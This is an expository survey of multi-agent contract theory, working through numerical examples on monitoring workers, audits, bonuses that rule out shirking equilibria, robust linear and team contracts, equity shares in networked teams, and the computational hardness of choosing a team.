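A principal deciding whether to pay for monitoring needs to compare its cost with the money it would save. In the two examples given by Babaioff and colleagues, this comparison favours monitoring when efforts are substitutes. They concluded instead that monitoring is more likely to be worthwhile when efforts are complements, because hidden effort can then destroy almost all of the profit.

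In the series example, observing effort raises the principal's profit by at most 1. In the parallel example, the gain is v/8 + 1/6 for project values v between 8 and 102.7, reaching 13 at the top of that range. A system that revealed everyone's effort at a cost of 2 would therefore pay for itself only in the parallel example, and only if v exceeded about 14.7.

The benefit of monitoring also depends on what it reveals. Feldman and colleagues found that a sender who can impose fines for lost packets saves nothing by seeing whether a packet survives each hop on a single path. The same was true in the earlier routing example, where the sender could not impose fines and had to pay rents. Neither result conflicts with the gain of 1 in the series example, which came from seeing effort. The outcome of a hop does not reveal effort, since a careful node may lose a packet and a careless one may pass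 it on. The table shows the expected total pay needed to make both agents work.

| What the principal sees | Both tasks must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Only the joint result | 3 | 15 |
| The result of each task | 3 | 3 |
| Each agent's effort | 2 | 2 |

If the principal can see the result of each task, each agent needs a bonus of 2 for succeeding at his own. He earns it three-quarters of the time, so it costs the principal 1.5 on average. In the series, the joint bonus already costs 1.5 per agent, so seeing each result saves nothing. With parallel routes, seeing each result cuts the total cost from 15 to 3, because an agent can no longer collect a bonus for his colleague's success. The principal can avoid paying any rent only by seeing effort itself.

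The principal doesn't need to watch all the time. Babaioff and colleagues note that if an agent's effort costs him c and the principal sees it with probability q, it is enough to pay him c/q when he is seen working and nothing otherwise. If effort costs 1 and the principal checks one time in ten, an agent found working would receive 10, so his expected pay for working would equal his cost.

Eidenbenz and Schmid, in *Combinatorial Agency with Audits*, combined random checks with success bonuses and charged the principal for each check. An agent whom the principal catches shirking loses his bonus even if the project succeeds. If π is the probability of a check, the smallest bonus becomes

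bᵢ = c / [t(S) − (1 − π) · t(S without i)]

Suppose the principal checks one of the two agents at random, so that π is ½. In the series example, total expected pay falls from 3 to 2.4, so the check is worth having if it costs less than 0.6. In the parallel example, total expected pay falls from 15 to about 3.5, so a principal who wants both agents to work should be willing to pay up to about 11.5 for the check. Eidenbenz and Schmid also showed that checks are worthless in a series if a shirker's task always fails, because the last term in the formula is then zero and π has no effect on the bonus.

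In these models, being able to check on agents can never hurt the principal, but real workers may resent being checked. Eidenbenz and Schmid cite an experiment by Armin Falk and a colleague in which principals earned 31 per cent less when agents disliked being controlled.

### Turning down free work

The principal can sometimes make more money by refusing free help. *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2009) gives an example with two parallel tasks. Each succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works and 0.2 if he shirks. Effort costs 1 and a success is worth 4, so the principal pays only one agent to work. The other agent's 0.2 chance of success without effort is the free help that the principal does better to refuse.

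| | Idle agent stays | Idle agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the paid agent works | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Chance of success if he shirks | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Bonus he needs | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| His expected pay | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Principal's profit | 1.61 | 1.87 |

By removing the idle agent, the principal loses 0.16 from fewer successes but saves 0.42 in pay, because the paid agent can no longer hope that someone else will rescue the project if he shirks. A principal who could see effort would have no reason to give up those successes.

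This advantage disappears for more valuable projects. The paper states that removing the idle agent is best up to a project value of 118.75, but its probabilities imply a limit of about 10.4. Above that limit, the extra successes from keeping the idle agent are worth more than the savings. Paying both agents to work becomes worthwhile at 118.75.

The paid agent must also believe that his colleague has really gone. Once he has done his work, the principal would gain by secretly letting the other agent try as well. If the paid agent expects this, the smaller bonus will not be enough to make him work.

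When efforts are complements, the principal never gains by refusing free help, because the help makes the paid agents' work more effective. Babaioff and colleagues proved that, among projects made up of independent tasks, only those in which every required task must succeed rule out a gain from refusing help whatever the success rates. In any other project, some pair of tasks can become substitutes, depending on how the remaining tasks turn out.

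The same reasoning can affect how a firm organises its workers. Suppose a product needs two parts, and the firm has two workers for each part. The firm can form two separate teams, each making both parts, and succeed if either team completes its product. Or it can pool the parts, so that any good first part fits any good second part. Pooling costs nothing and gives the firm more ways to succeed. With the same success rates and effort costs as before, the chance of success when all four work is 0.92 with pooling and 0.87 with separate teams.

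But pooling also gives each worker a substitute. To make all four work, the firm would have to promise each a bonus of 8.68 if it pools the parts, compared with 5.79 if it keeps the teams separate. When a finished product is worth 110, a firm that pools the parts earns the most, about 74, by paying just one worker for each part. With separate teams, it pays all four and earns nearly 76. Pooling becomes the better choice again if the product is valuable enough, because the higher chance of success then outweighs the larger bonuses.

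## 2004 to 2021: The price of ruling out an equilibrium in which everyone shirks

Babaioff and colleagues assumed that agents play whichever equilibrium is best for the principal. But team bonuses often allow two equilibria, one in which everybody works and another in which everybody shirks.

In the series example, the chance of success is 1/16 if neither agent works, 3/16 if one does and 9/16 if both do. A bonus of 8/3, or about 2.67, makes each agent just willing to work if the other does. Suppose the principal offers each of them slightly more, 2.70. The table shows each agent's expected earnings minus the cost of effort, with the first agent's figure first.

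| | Second agent works | Second agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works | 0.52, 0.52 | −0.49, 0.51 |
| First agent shirks | 0.51, −0.49 | 0.17, 0.17 |

Both working is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both shirking, because an agent who works alone loses 0.49. At this bonus an agent prefers to work only if he is more than 98 per cent sure that his colleague will.

### One agent who would work alone

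In *Incentives and Discrimination*, a set of slides on his 2004 article of the same name, Winter (2024) looks for the cheapest bonuses that make everyone working the only equilibrium. At least one agent must be willing to work even if nobody else does, since otherwise everyone shirking remains an equilibrium. In the series example, this agent needs a bonus of slightly more than 8. The other agent, knowing that the first will work, needs only slightly more than 8/3.

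The two bonuses total 10.67, twice the 5.33 needed to make working an equilibrium but not the only one. Average pay also doubles, from 3 to 6. A principal who insists on ruling out the equilibrium in which everyone shirks therefore hires only if a success is worth at least 12, instead of 6.

Equal bonuses would cost even more, because each would have to exceed 8 to rule out the equilibrium in which both agents shirk. Overpaying one agent to reassure the other is cheaper. The favoured agent keeps a rent of 3.5 and his colleague 0.5, although they do identical work. The principal can give either agent the larger bonus, but both must know who gets it.

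In Winter's general model, each of n agents has a task that succeeds for certain if he works and with probability α if he shirks, and the project needs every task. An agent who can count on exactly k others to work needs a bonus of

v(k) = c / (αⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ − αⁿ⁻ᵏ)

The principal pays v(0) to one agent, v(1) to the next, and so on. With three agents, α = ½ and c = 1, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. Tiny differences between agents then decide who gets which bonus. If their effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, Winter's bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The agent with the lowest cost gets the largest bonus, because the first bonus in the ranking is eight times its recipient's cost.

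Winter proved that every optimal contract pays all the agents differently if and only if each extra worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. When the agents' efforts are substitutes, the problem can disappear. In the parallel example, an agent needs a bonus of 8 to work if the colleague works, but only 8/3 if the colleague shirks. Equal bonuses slightly above 8 therefore leave only the equilibrium in which everyone works, at no extra cost.

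Some projects fit neither description. In *Unique Implementation in Team Production*, Wu (2024) considers three agents, each with an effort cost of ½. Their project succeeds with probability 0 if nobody works, ½ if one agent works, ⅔ if two do and 1 if all three do. The second worker adds little because two people who disagree are deadlocked, and the third breaks the tie. Bonuses of 1.5 each support an equilibrium in which all three work, but also three others in which only one does. The cheapest bonuses that remove those three equilibria are just over 3 for two of the agents and just over 1.5 for the third.

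### Contracts that affect other people

The same issue arises when the principal can see and pay for each agent's action, as long as one agent's choice affects the others. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies a principal who trades separately with many agents. It asks what happens if she cannot steer them to her preferred equilibrium, or cannot offer them different contracts. The answers depend on whether agents become more or less eager to trade when others trade more.

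*Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture by Halac (2024), gives a two-agent example in which each agent is more eager to join if the other does. Switching to a new payment system costs a shop 2 if it switches alone and 1 if the other shop switches too. Paying each shop 1 makes joint switching an equilibrium, but neither would switch alone, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither switches. To be sure that both switch, the provider must pay 2 to one shop and 1 to the other, or 2 to each if it has to make them the same offer. When agents become less eager as others join, the smallest payments that make joining an equilibrium for everyone already rule out any other equilibrium.

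Halac also describes joint work with Ilan Kremer and Winter on who should come first when agents differ. A firm wants 20 from one investor and 10 from another, its chance of success is the capital it raises divided by 30, and a safe investment returns 10 per cent. If the larger investor comes first, he must be willing to invest alone, with a two-thirds chance of success, so he needs a return of 15 per cent. The smaller investor can then count on success and accepts 10 per cent, so the firm pays 4 in total. In the opposite order it would pay 30 per cent on 10 and 10 per cent on 20, a total of 5. The firm therefore does better to put the larger investor first and give him the higher rate.

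### Agents who do not know their place in the ranking

In Winter's model, agents know one another's bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, showed that a principal can pay less and still guarantee that everyone works if each agent knows only his own bonus.

Their scheme for two agents amounts to a draw of numbered tickets. In the series example, the principal picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. She tosses a coin to decide which agent gets the ticket with that number, and gives the other the next number up. Each agent sees only his own ticket, but both know the rules. After a success, she pays slightly more than 8 to the holder of ticket 1, slightly more than 8/3 to the holder of ticket 101, and slightly more than 4 to anybody else.

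1. An agent with ticket 1 works, because 8 is enough even if his colleague shirks.
2. An agent with ticket 2 knows that his colleague is equally likely to hold ticket 1 or ticket 3. Ticket 1 works, so there is at least an even chance that the colleague works. His own effort then adds on average at least (6/16 + 2/16)/2, or ¼, to the chance of success, and a bonus of 4 is enough.
3. An agent with ticket 3 can count on ticket 2 in the same way, and so on up to ticket 100.
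4. An agent with ticket 101 knows that his colleague holds ticket 100 and will work, so he needs only 8/3.

Both agents therefore work, whatever tickets they hold. In 98 draws out of 100, each gets a bonus of 4, and the bonuses total 8.03 on average instead of 10.67. With more tickets, the average falls towards 8.

The saving arises because extra confidence in a colleague reduces the bonus an agent needs most when he starts with little. Raising his confidence from zero to one half cuts the bonus from 8 to 4, while raising it from one half to certainty saves only another 1.33. Two agents who are each half sure therefore cost less than one who is certain and one who has no assurance. This saving would not arise with the shops, because their payments do not depend on success. A shop that was half sure of the other would need a payment of 1.5, so two such shops would cost 3, the same as one that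 is certain and one that has no assurance.

Halac and colleagues proved that, if agents always know their own bonuses, no cheaper contract can guarantee work when efforts are complements. With n identical agents, each bonus approaches

nc / (Pₙ − P₀)

where Pₙ is the chance of success if everyone works and P₀ the chance if nobody does. Treating identical agents differently is then not only unnecessary but wasteful. The table applies the formulas to Winter's model with α = ½ and c = 1, in which success is certain if everyone works.

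| Agents | Total if working need only be one equilibrium | Guarantee with private bonuses | Guarantee with public bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 25.8 | 62 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 2,046 |

Private bonuses also change smoothly when agents differ. If the second agent's effort in the series example costs 2 instead of 1, the private bonuses are about 4.83 for the first agent and 6.83 for the second. The second agent, who is less able, gets more money but a smaller multiple of his cost. With public bonuses he gets less money than the first agent, 5.33 compared with 8. Keeping the ranking uncertain saves money in this example until one agent's effort costs nine times the other's.

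### What secrecy requires

The scheme fails if agents can show each other their tickets. Two agents who hold tickets 50 and 51 would learn that neither is willing to work alone for 4, and both could shirk. Refusing to show a ticket may not help, since colleagues can assume the worst about anyone who refuses. Halac and colleagues found that voluntary, verifiable disclosure can leave the principal no better off than with public contracts. They suggest this is one reason many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay. They also warn that pay transparency rules might fail to reduce discrimination, or even encourage it. That warning applies to pay differences that exist to prevent coordination failure, and the model is not evidence of how common those are.

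The agents must also trust the draw. If the principal secretly gave both of them ticket 101, each would believe his colleague held ticket 100, and both would work for 8/3. Halac and colleagues rule this out by assuming the principal can commit to the odds. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that unequal "divide and conquer" offers cannot arise when offers are private and an agent who gets a surprising offer does not change his beliefs about the others' offers. A generous bonus for one agent can reassure the other agent only if that agent knows about it or trusts the rule that produced it.

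The chain of reasoning is also long. The holder of ticket 50 must trust the holder of ticket 49 to trust the holder of ticket 48, and so on down to ticket 1. The principal can shorten the chain by drawing from only ten numbers, which raises the average total to 8.27.

If agents need not know even their own bonuses, the guarantee becomes almost free. Halac and colleagues describe a scheme that would work as follows in the series example. Each agent has a separate 1 per cent chance of drawing a red card, which pays just over 8 for a success. An agent with a white card gets about 267 for a success if his colleague drew red, and nothing otherwise. An agent with a red card always works. An agent with a white card also works, because his effort affects his pay only when his colleague has a red card and is therefore working. The bonuses average 5.44 in total, close to the minimum of 5.33, but few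 people would accept a job that pays nothing for a success about 98 times in 100. Halac and colleagues say this degree of secrecy may be unrealistic.

### Whether the guarantee is worth buying

The principal could save all this money by telling both agents to work and paying each 2.70. They would have good reason to comply, since each expects 0.52 if both work and 0.17 if both shirk. Winter acknowledged that raising the minimum bonuses very slightly is enough if agents can coordinate as a group. Members of an established team who talk every day may well be able to do so.

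However, a promise to work is weak evidence that an agent will work, because an agent who plans to shirk would make the same promise. At a bonus of 2.70, his expected pay rises from 0.17 to 0.51 if his colleague works. Fleckinger and colleagues add that at the exact minimum bonus, even a small chance that a colleague will shirk makes shirking the better choice. They cite MacLeod's 1987 argument that agents have to learn to expect work from one another, which is harder when people often change employers.

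Groups sometimes fail in this way, as Nalbantian and Schotter's students did under the group target. But the students were anonymous and could not talk to each other, so the result is poor evidence of how often a workplace team would fail.

Whether the principal should pay for the guarantee depends on how likely she thinks general shirking is. Suppose a success is worth 20. With bonuses of 2.70, she earns 8.21 if the agents coordinate on working and 0.91 if they coordinate on shirking. Winter's public contract earns her 5.25 for certain, so it is better than those bonuses only if she puts the chance of general shirking above about 41 per cent. Private bonuses earn her nearly 6.75 and are better than the bonuses of 2.70 once that chance exceeds about 20 per cent.

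Ranked contracts can make sense even when the principal does not expect the worst. Chan proved in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that they are optimal in a large class of problems under any prediction more pessimistic than a standard one called potential maximisation. For the two shops, that standard prediction amounts to each giving the other even odds of switching. Each would then need 1.5, so the ranked payments of 2 and 1 cost no more in total. With success bonuses, by contrast, agents who gave each other even odds would work for public bonuses of just over 4 each, which together are well below Winter's total.

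Wu examined how the cost of the guarantee depends on what agents know about each other. If only the number of workers matters, the guarantee costs the same whether agents correctly predict one another's plans or can only reason about what a rational colleague might do. When agents have different skills, it can cost more if they cannot predict one another's plans.

### Removing the bad equilibrium without unequal pay

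A principal can sometimes reorganise the work instead. If the second agent in the series example can see whether the first has worked, bonuses just above 2 and 8/3 are enough, and everyone shirking is no longer a credible outcome. If one person can do both tasks at a cost of 1 each, a single bonus of just over 4 is enough, with nobody to coordinate with. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, lets the firm choose its production technology along with the bonuses, and finds that the best combination pays identical workers equally.

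*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2025) surveys the wider field. *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) has since proposed a scheme with equal pay and no secrets, in which a public choice between contracts may help when agents must work unseen and at the same time. In the series example, the first agent would publicly choose "collaborate" or "monopolize", and both agents would then decide privately whether to work. If he chose "collaborate", a success would pay each agent 2.70. If he chose "monopolize", it would pay him 8.07 and his colleague nothing.

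The first agent can secure 0.513 by monopolizing and working alone. If he collaborates and then shirks, he gets at most 0.506. His colleague can therefore infer that an agent who collaborates intends to work, and so works too. Collaborating is then worth 0.519 to the first agent, slightly more than monopolizing. The principal can lower the total from 5.40 to as close to 5.33 as desired, though this narrows the gaps between the three payoffs. In larger teams, everyone but the lowest-ranked agent chooses between monopolizing and collaborating, and the highest-ranked agent who monopolizes gets the large bonus.

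Yuan's scheme relies on agents ruling out plans that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and expecting their colleagues to do the same. It still leaves a Nash equilibrium in which the second agent would shirk even after seeing his colleague choose to collaborate. The first agent therefore does better to monopolize, and the project has only a 3/16 chance of success.

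## 2015 to 2024: Contracts for a principal who does not know what the team can do

The contracts in the last three sections depend on exact probabilities. In the series example, if one agent's shirking lowered the chance of success to 4/16 instead of 3/16, each agent would need a bonus of 3.2, and a principal who still offered 8/3 would get no work from either. Few employers know such figures, and many teams use much simpler pay. Partners, for instance, commonly divide their profit in fixed shares. From 2015, economists asked whether such simple contracts might be justified when a principal does not know what her agents can do.

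### One agent with unknown alternatives

In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll worked out the case of a single agent. Suppose a principal knows that an agent can work at a cost of 0.6 and produce output worth 10 or 20, with equal probability. If his only alternative were to produce nothing, she could pay him 4 per cent of output, because 4 per cent of the average output of 15 is 0.6, which covers his cost. But he may have other options that she doesn't know about. At 4 per cent he only breaks even by working, so he would prefer any costless activity that produced a little output.

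Suppose she gives him 20 per cent instead. He can now expect 3 from working, or 2.4 after his cost, so he will choose something else only if it leaves him with at least 2.4. His share can average that much only if output averages at least 12. The principal keeps four-fifths of output, so her expected profit is at least 9.6 whatever else the agent is able to do.

In general, if the known work produces E on average and costs c, a share s guarantees the principal

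(1 − s)(E − c/s)

The best share is √(c/E), which guarantees (√E − √c)². In the example, that share is 20 per cent.

A bonus paid only for high output guarantees the principal less than a 20 per cent share does. Suppose she pays the agent 4 for an output of 20 and nothing for an output of 10. Working then leaves him with 1.4, and he would do as well with a gamble that takes no effort and produces 20 with probability 0.35 and otherwise nothing. The principal would average only 5.6 from that gamble. If she also pays him 2 for an output of 10, which restores the 20 per cent share, her guarantee rises to 9.6. The extra payment makes work more attractive, so a gamble has to produce more before it tempts him. Carroll's general proof uses the same idea to show that some linear contract, meaning a fixed share of output, guarantees the principal at least as much as any other contract.

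### Why the agents' pay must move together

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) extended this reasoning to several agents. The agents know all the actions available to each of them, but the principal knows only some. She judges a contract by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest expected profit it could give her in any game that includes the actions she knows about. If a game has several equilibria, she counts the best one for her. Everyone is risk-neutral, and payments cannot be negative. An airline is in a similar position when it sets one pay scheme for cabin crews who will face different aircraft, passengers and delays.

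Contests do badly by this standard. Suppose a bonus of 8 goes to whichever of two salespeople sells more, and they split it if they tie. Unknown to their employer, each can poach the other's customers without any effort. Someone who poaches while the other sells honestly is certain to win, but if both poach, they drive all the customers away and tie at zero. When both are honest, at least one of them expects 4 or less and would rather poach for 8. The other then does better to poach as well and collect 4, so the employer pays 8 and gets no sales.

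Individual bonuses can fail too. Suppose each of two salespeople gets 4 for meeting a personal target. Working costs each of them 1 and gives them a one-half chance of meeting it. The table shows what could happen if they discover a series of costless tactics, each of which helps the person who adopts it and hurts the other.

| Latest change | First's expected pay | Second's expected pay |
|---|---|---|
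| None, both work | 2 | 2 |
| First adopts a new tactic | 2.1 | 1 |
| Second responds | 1 | 1.1 |
| First responds | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second responds | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Every change benefits the person who makes it, yet after four changes they meet their targets only 2.5 and 5 per cent of the time.

Dai and Toikka's general argument has three steps:

1. Plot the agents' pay for each outcome as a point, with one axis for each agent. An unknown action can mix outcomes in any proportions, so it can produce any average of these points.
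2. If the points do not all lie on one line along which nobody's pay falls as another's rises, the agents can disagree about which outcomes are better. Give them free actions that let each in turn gain at another's expense, as in the table, and set the results of all other combinations so that the agents never settle on anything else.
3. These moves can bring the team as close as desired to its worst outcome. The exception is when the agents already know a costless way to reach the outcome that pays everyone most, but then the principal could have had that outcome without paying for it.

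A contract that lets one agent gain at another's expense guarantees the principal no more than paying nothing. To guarantee herself more, she has to tie everyone's pay to a single measure of the team's performance, even if she can observe individual results. This conflicts with Holmström's principle that pay should use every informative signal, because that principle assumes she knows how each action affects the signals, which she doesn't here.

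If partners own their output, it follows that each should get a fixed share of it. Budget balance and the ban on negative payments mean that no partner is paid when output is worth nothing. Each partner's pay must then rise from zero in proportion to the others', and since the payments must add up to output, each is a constant fraction of it. A principal who owns the output must also decide how the agents' total pay depends on it. This choice involves a single payment, so Carroll's argument applies, and a fixed share of output is again best.

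### What two agents can guarantee

Suppose two agents can produce an output of 25 if the first makes an effort that costs him 1 and the second makes one that costs him 4. The surplus is 20. The agents may also have other options.

Suppose they are partners with shares α₁ and α₂. The first might switch to an alternative that takes no effort and lowers output by as much as 1/α₁, since his pay would fall by 1, exactly the effort cost he saves. The second might then switch to one that lowers output by as much as a further 4/α₂. With shares of one-third and two-thirds, output could fall by 3 and then by 6, leaving 16.

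Nothing worse can happen in equilibrium. Consider the quantity

P = expected output − Σᵢ (cost to partner i)/αᵢ

When one partner changes his action, his own payoff changes by αᵢ times the change in P. No partner can therefore gain by leaving the combination of actions with the highest P, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The known plan has a P of 25 − 3 − 6 = 16, so the equilibrium's P is at least 16, and its surplus is at least as large as its P.

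The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the partners' costs, and they guarantee a surplus of

E − (Σᵢ √cᵢ)²

where E is the known plan's expected output and cᵢ its cost to partner i. In the example this is 25 − (1 + 2)² = 16, compared with 15 under equal shares. The partner with the costlier task gets more, but less than in proportion to his cost.

An owner who wants profit faces a second loss because she keeps part of the output. The most she can guarantee herself is (√E − Σᵢ √cᵢ)², which is 4 here. To secure it, she gives the first agent 20 per cent of output and the second 40 per cent. In the worst case output falls to 10, and she keeps 4. If a single agent could do the whole job at a cost of 5, she could guarantee herself about 7.6.

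This is consistent with Holmström's 1982 theorem that balanced rules cannot reach the first best. The partners' guarantee of 16 is below the known plan's surplus of 20 because each partner bears only part of the loss when he sacrifices output. For n identical partners, the guarantee is positive only if the known output is more than n times their total effort cost.

The worst case also covers partners to whom the 1982 theorem does not apply, such as the two loaders when working cost them 6 each. Their guaranteed surplus is 24 − (√6 + √6)² = 0, because they might be able to choose intermediate levels of effort, which would let each shirk a little at a time.

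Fixed shares also protect the principal from collusion, because agents can raise their total pay only by raising the value of output, which raises her profit as well. But Dai and Toikka acknowledged that preparing for every conceivable game is a strong requirement, and that many real teams do not have linear pay. They also assumed that the principal cannot base the contract on the agents' reports of what they can do. If she could, there would be an equilibrium in which the agents told the truth, and she would no longer need a contract for every contingency.

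### When agents cannot affect each other's work

*Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) studies a principal who does not know everything her agents can do, but knows that they have the same options, work on separate tasks and cannot influence each other's results. She must offer them the same terms. The best contract then makes each agent's pay rise with the other's success, but it is not linear.

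In Kambhampati's main example, a completed task is worth 1, and an agent can complete it for certain at a cost of ¼. Carroll's formula gives ½ as the best individual bonus. Under that bonus, the principal's guarantee is ¼ per agent, because an agent might have a free alternative that succeeds half the time.

Now suppose she pays ½ to each agent only if both succeed. An agent who expects his colleague to succeed faces the same choice as before. But if both switch to the free alternative, each collects the bonus only a quarter of the time, so the principal pays less than before and earns ⅜ per agent.

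The difficulty is that they may have more than one alternative. If each switches to something slightly easier, success becomes less likely, so each has less reason to try and may switch again. When an agent's colleague succeeds with probability p, the agent's own success is worth p times the bonus b to him. To save a small effort cost d, he will accept a fall of d/(pb) in his chance of success. Adding up these falls until the whole cost c has gone gives a final probability of

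p = √(1 − 2c/b)

That probability is zero when the bonus is ½ and rises to ½ when the bonus is ⅔. The contract with the larger bonus guarantees the principal ½ × (1 − ½ × ⅔) = ⅓ per agent and is the best in the example.

The table compares the guarantees per agent in this example under the two sets of assumptions.

| What each agent receives | Agents cannot affect each other | Agents might affect each other |
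|---|---|---|
| About 35 per cent of the two tasks' total value | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| ½ for succeeding individually | 0.25 | 0 |
| ⅔ if both succeed | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Team pay is best in both results, but its best form depends on whether the agents might sabotage each other. If they might, individual bonuses guarantee the principal nothing. If the principal can rule sabotage out, sharing the total value wastes money, because an agent's share of his colleague's success rewards him for something he cannot change. The joint bonus does nearly as well as the linear contract even in the second column, because both agents still gain and lose together.

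Kambhampati proved that the best contract is nonlinear for any number of such agents, but found its exact form only for two agents whose tasks either succeed or fail. When the tasks produce little surplus, the best contract adds an individual bonus to the joint one. Rees, Zax and Herries found roughly this kind of pay in a study of 3,500 telephone-company sales workers. Most of the workers earned a nonlinear function of their own and their group's revenue, although they took calls individually. Kambhampati suggests robustness as a plausible reason, but we cannot infer the company's reason from the pay scheme alone.

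### How much insiders and outside investors should own

Dai and Toikka's formula divides shares by effort cost alone. Two other lines of work assume that the principal knows the technology and ask what else should matter. Ozdenoren and Rubanov (2022), in *Profit Sharing and Incentives*, considered workers who dislike risk and an outside investor who doesn't mind it but contributes no effort. Output is the sum of the workers' efforts plus luck, and an effort of e costs worker i μᵢe²/2. The firm can also pay each worker a bonus based on a noisy measure of his effort. The worker's claim to shares depends on

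Dᵢ = 1/[μᵢ + 1/(γᵢmᵢ)]

where γᵢ is his aversion to risk and mᵢ the variance of the noise in the measure. If the outsider holds any shares, worker i's share is

λᵢ = Dᵢ/(Dᵢ + γᵢv)

where v is the variance of output due to luck, and the outsider has the rest. Workers who are productive and hard to measure should therefore own more. Those whose effort is easy to measure can rely on bonuses.

For example, suppose a manager and a machine operator both have μ and γ equal to 1. The noise in measured effort has a variance of 4 for the manager and ¼ for the operator, so D is 0.8 for the manager and 0.2 for the operator.

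| Variance of output due to luck | Manager | Operator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 3.2 | 20% | 6% | 74% |

The outsider holds shares only if every worker does, because a worker's first small share makes him work noticeably harder and exposes him to almost no risk. That share is always worth more if he holds it than if an outsider does. If a firm adds branches that have good and bad years together, its risk grows faster than its size, and outsiders end up with nearly all the shares. If the branches' luck largely cancels out, the workers with the highest D keep all the shares.

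Ozdenoren and Rubanov suggest that this helps explain why lawyers and consultants form partnerships. They note that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann doubted that the difficulty of monitoring explains who owns law firms.

### Shares when one agent's effort strengthens another's

Ozdenoren and Rubanov's workers simply add to output. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023), in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, asked who should hold equity when some pairs of agents make each other more productive. The project's chance of success rises with

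Y = Σᵢ aᵢ + (β/2) Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

where aᵢ is agent i's effort, Gᵢⱼ the strength of the link between agents i and j, and β the overall strength of such links. The agents are risk-neutral and equally productive on their own. At the best division, the sum

Σⱼ Gᵢⱼσⱼ

is the same for every agent i who holds shares, where σⱼ is agent j's share. Everyone with equity therefore has collaborators who hold the same total, counting stronger links for more. If one agent's collaborators held more than another's, the principal could gain by moving shares to the agent whose effort they would make more productive.

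Suppose the first agent has a link of strength 1 with the second and 0.8 with the third. The table shows how the division of a fixed amount of equity among the agents should change as the link between the second and third grows stronger.

| Link between second and third | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 36% | 27% |

The second agent becomes more useful to the team but gets a smaller share, because the stronger link makes it worth including the third agent, whose equity has to come from the other two. An agent may therefore have reason to avoid a collaboration that would help the project. By contrast, Claveria Mayol (2024), in *Moral Hazard with Network Effects*, found that stronger links never weaken an agent's incentives when the principal can measure individual output and the links affect how willing people are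 to work.

The principal should also keep equity within a close-knit group, where any two shareholders are linked either directly or through a third. If all links are equally strong, it is optimal to divide the equity equally among the largest group in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, later allowed agents to differ in productivity and in how much they value money. For any outcome, the best contract makes

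productivity × centrality × marginal utility of money

equal across all the agents it pays. Productivity is the direct effect of an agent's effort on the team's performance, adjusted for how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. Centrality measures the total effect of motivating him, including the extra work that his effort encourages from others. The marginal utility of money falls as pay rises, so if two agents value money alike, the one with the higher product of productivity and centrality should get more.

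In one example, two agents are twice as productive on their own as two others but only half as good at making colleagues productive. When links hardly matter, the first pair should get about sixteen times as much as the second. As links become more important, the ratio falls until the second pair should get much more than the first.

Productivity and centrality depend on the current contract, so Dasaratha and colleagues suggest that a principal measure the links in her team and then shift a little pay towards agents for whom the product of the two is too high. Small measurement errors do little harm if the links are moderate or the team is well connected. They can do serious harm when a team consists of two nearly separate groups with strong links inside each, because a slight error about which group has the stronger links can lead her to move pay to the wrong one.

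## 2022 to 2026: Computing good team contracts

Moving a little pay at a time from one agent to another can improve a contract for an existing team. A principal who has yet to choose her team has a harder problem, because n candidates can form 2ⁿ teams. Forty candidates can form more than a trillion. She can't choose by scoring each candidate separately, because the pay each agent needs depends on who else works.

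From 2022, computer scientists asked how close a principal can get to the best team without checking them all. The model that most of them use comes from Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*. As in Babaioff and colleagues' model, each agent works or shirks and the project succeeds or fails. A success is worth 1 to the principal, so the chance of success when the agents in S work, f(S), is also the expected reward. She promises each agent a share of it, and the smallest share that gets him to work is again his cost divided by what his effort adds to the chance of success. Her expected profit from team S is therefore

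g(S) = (1 − Σᵢ cᵢ/[f(S) − f(S without i)]) · f(S)

where the sum covers the agents in S. The first factor is the part of the reward that she keeps.

Suppose each of three agents adds 0.3 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.09. Each then needs a share of 0.3.

| Agents hired | Chance of success | Total share | Principal's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
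| Two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

In the first best, all three agents work, but the principal hires only two because adding the third would raise the chance of success by half while cutting the share she keeps to a quarter of what it is with two.

When agents are identical, the principal only has to choose how many to hire. When they differ, finding the exact best team can be as hard as dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same total. For example, suppose five agents contribute 0.31, 0.27, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.09, and each one's cost is the square of his contribution. Each then needs a share equal to his contribution, so a team whose contributions total x earns the principal x(1 − x). She can earn the maximum of 0.25 only if some team's contributions total exactly 0.5. Here the agents contributing 0.31 and 0.19 form such a team, but with hundreds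 of agents and long decimals, nobody knows a fast way to find one or to rule one out.

Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers assume that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved this assumption, which is written P ≠ NP.

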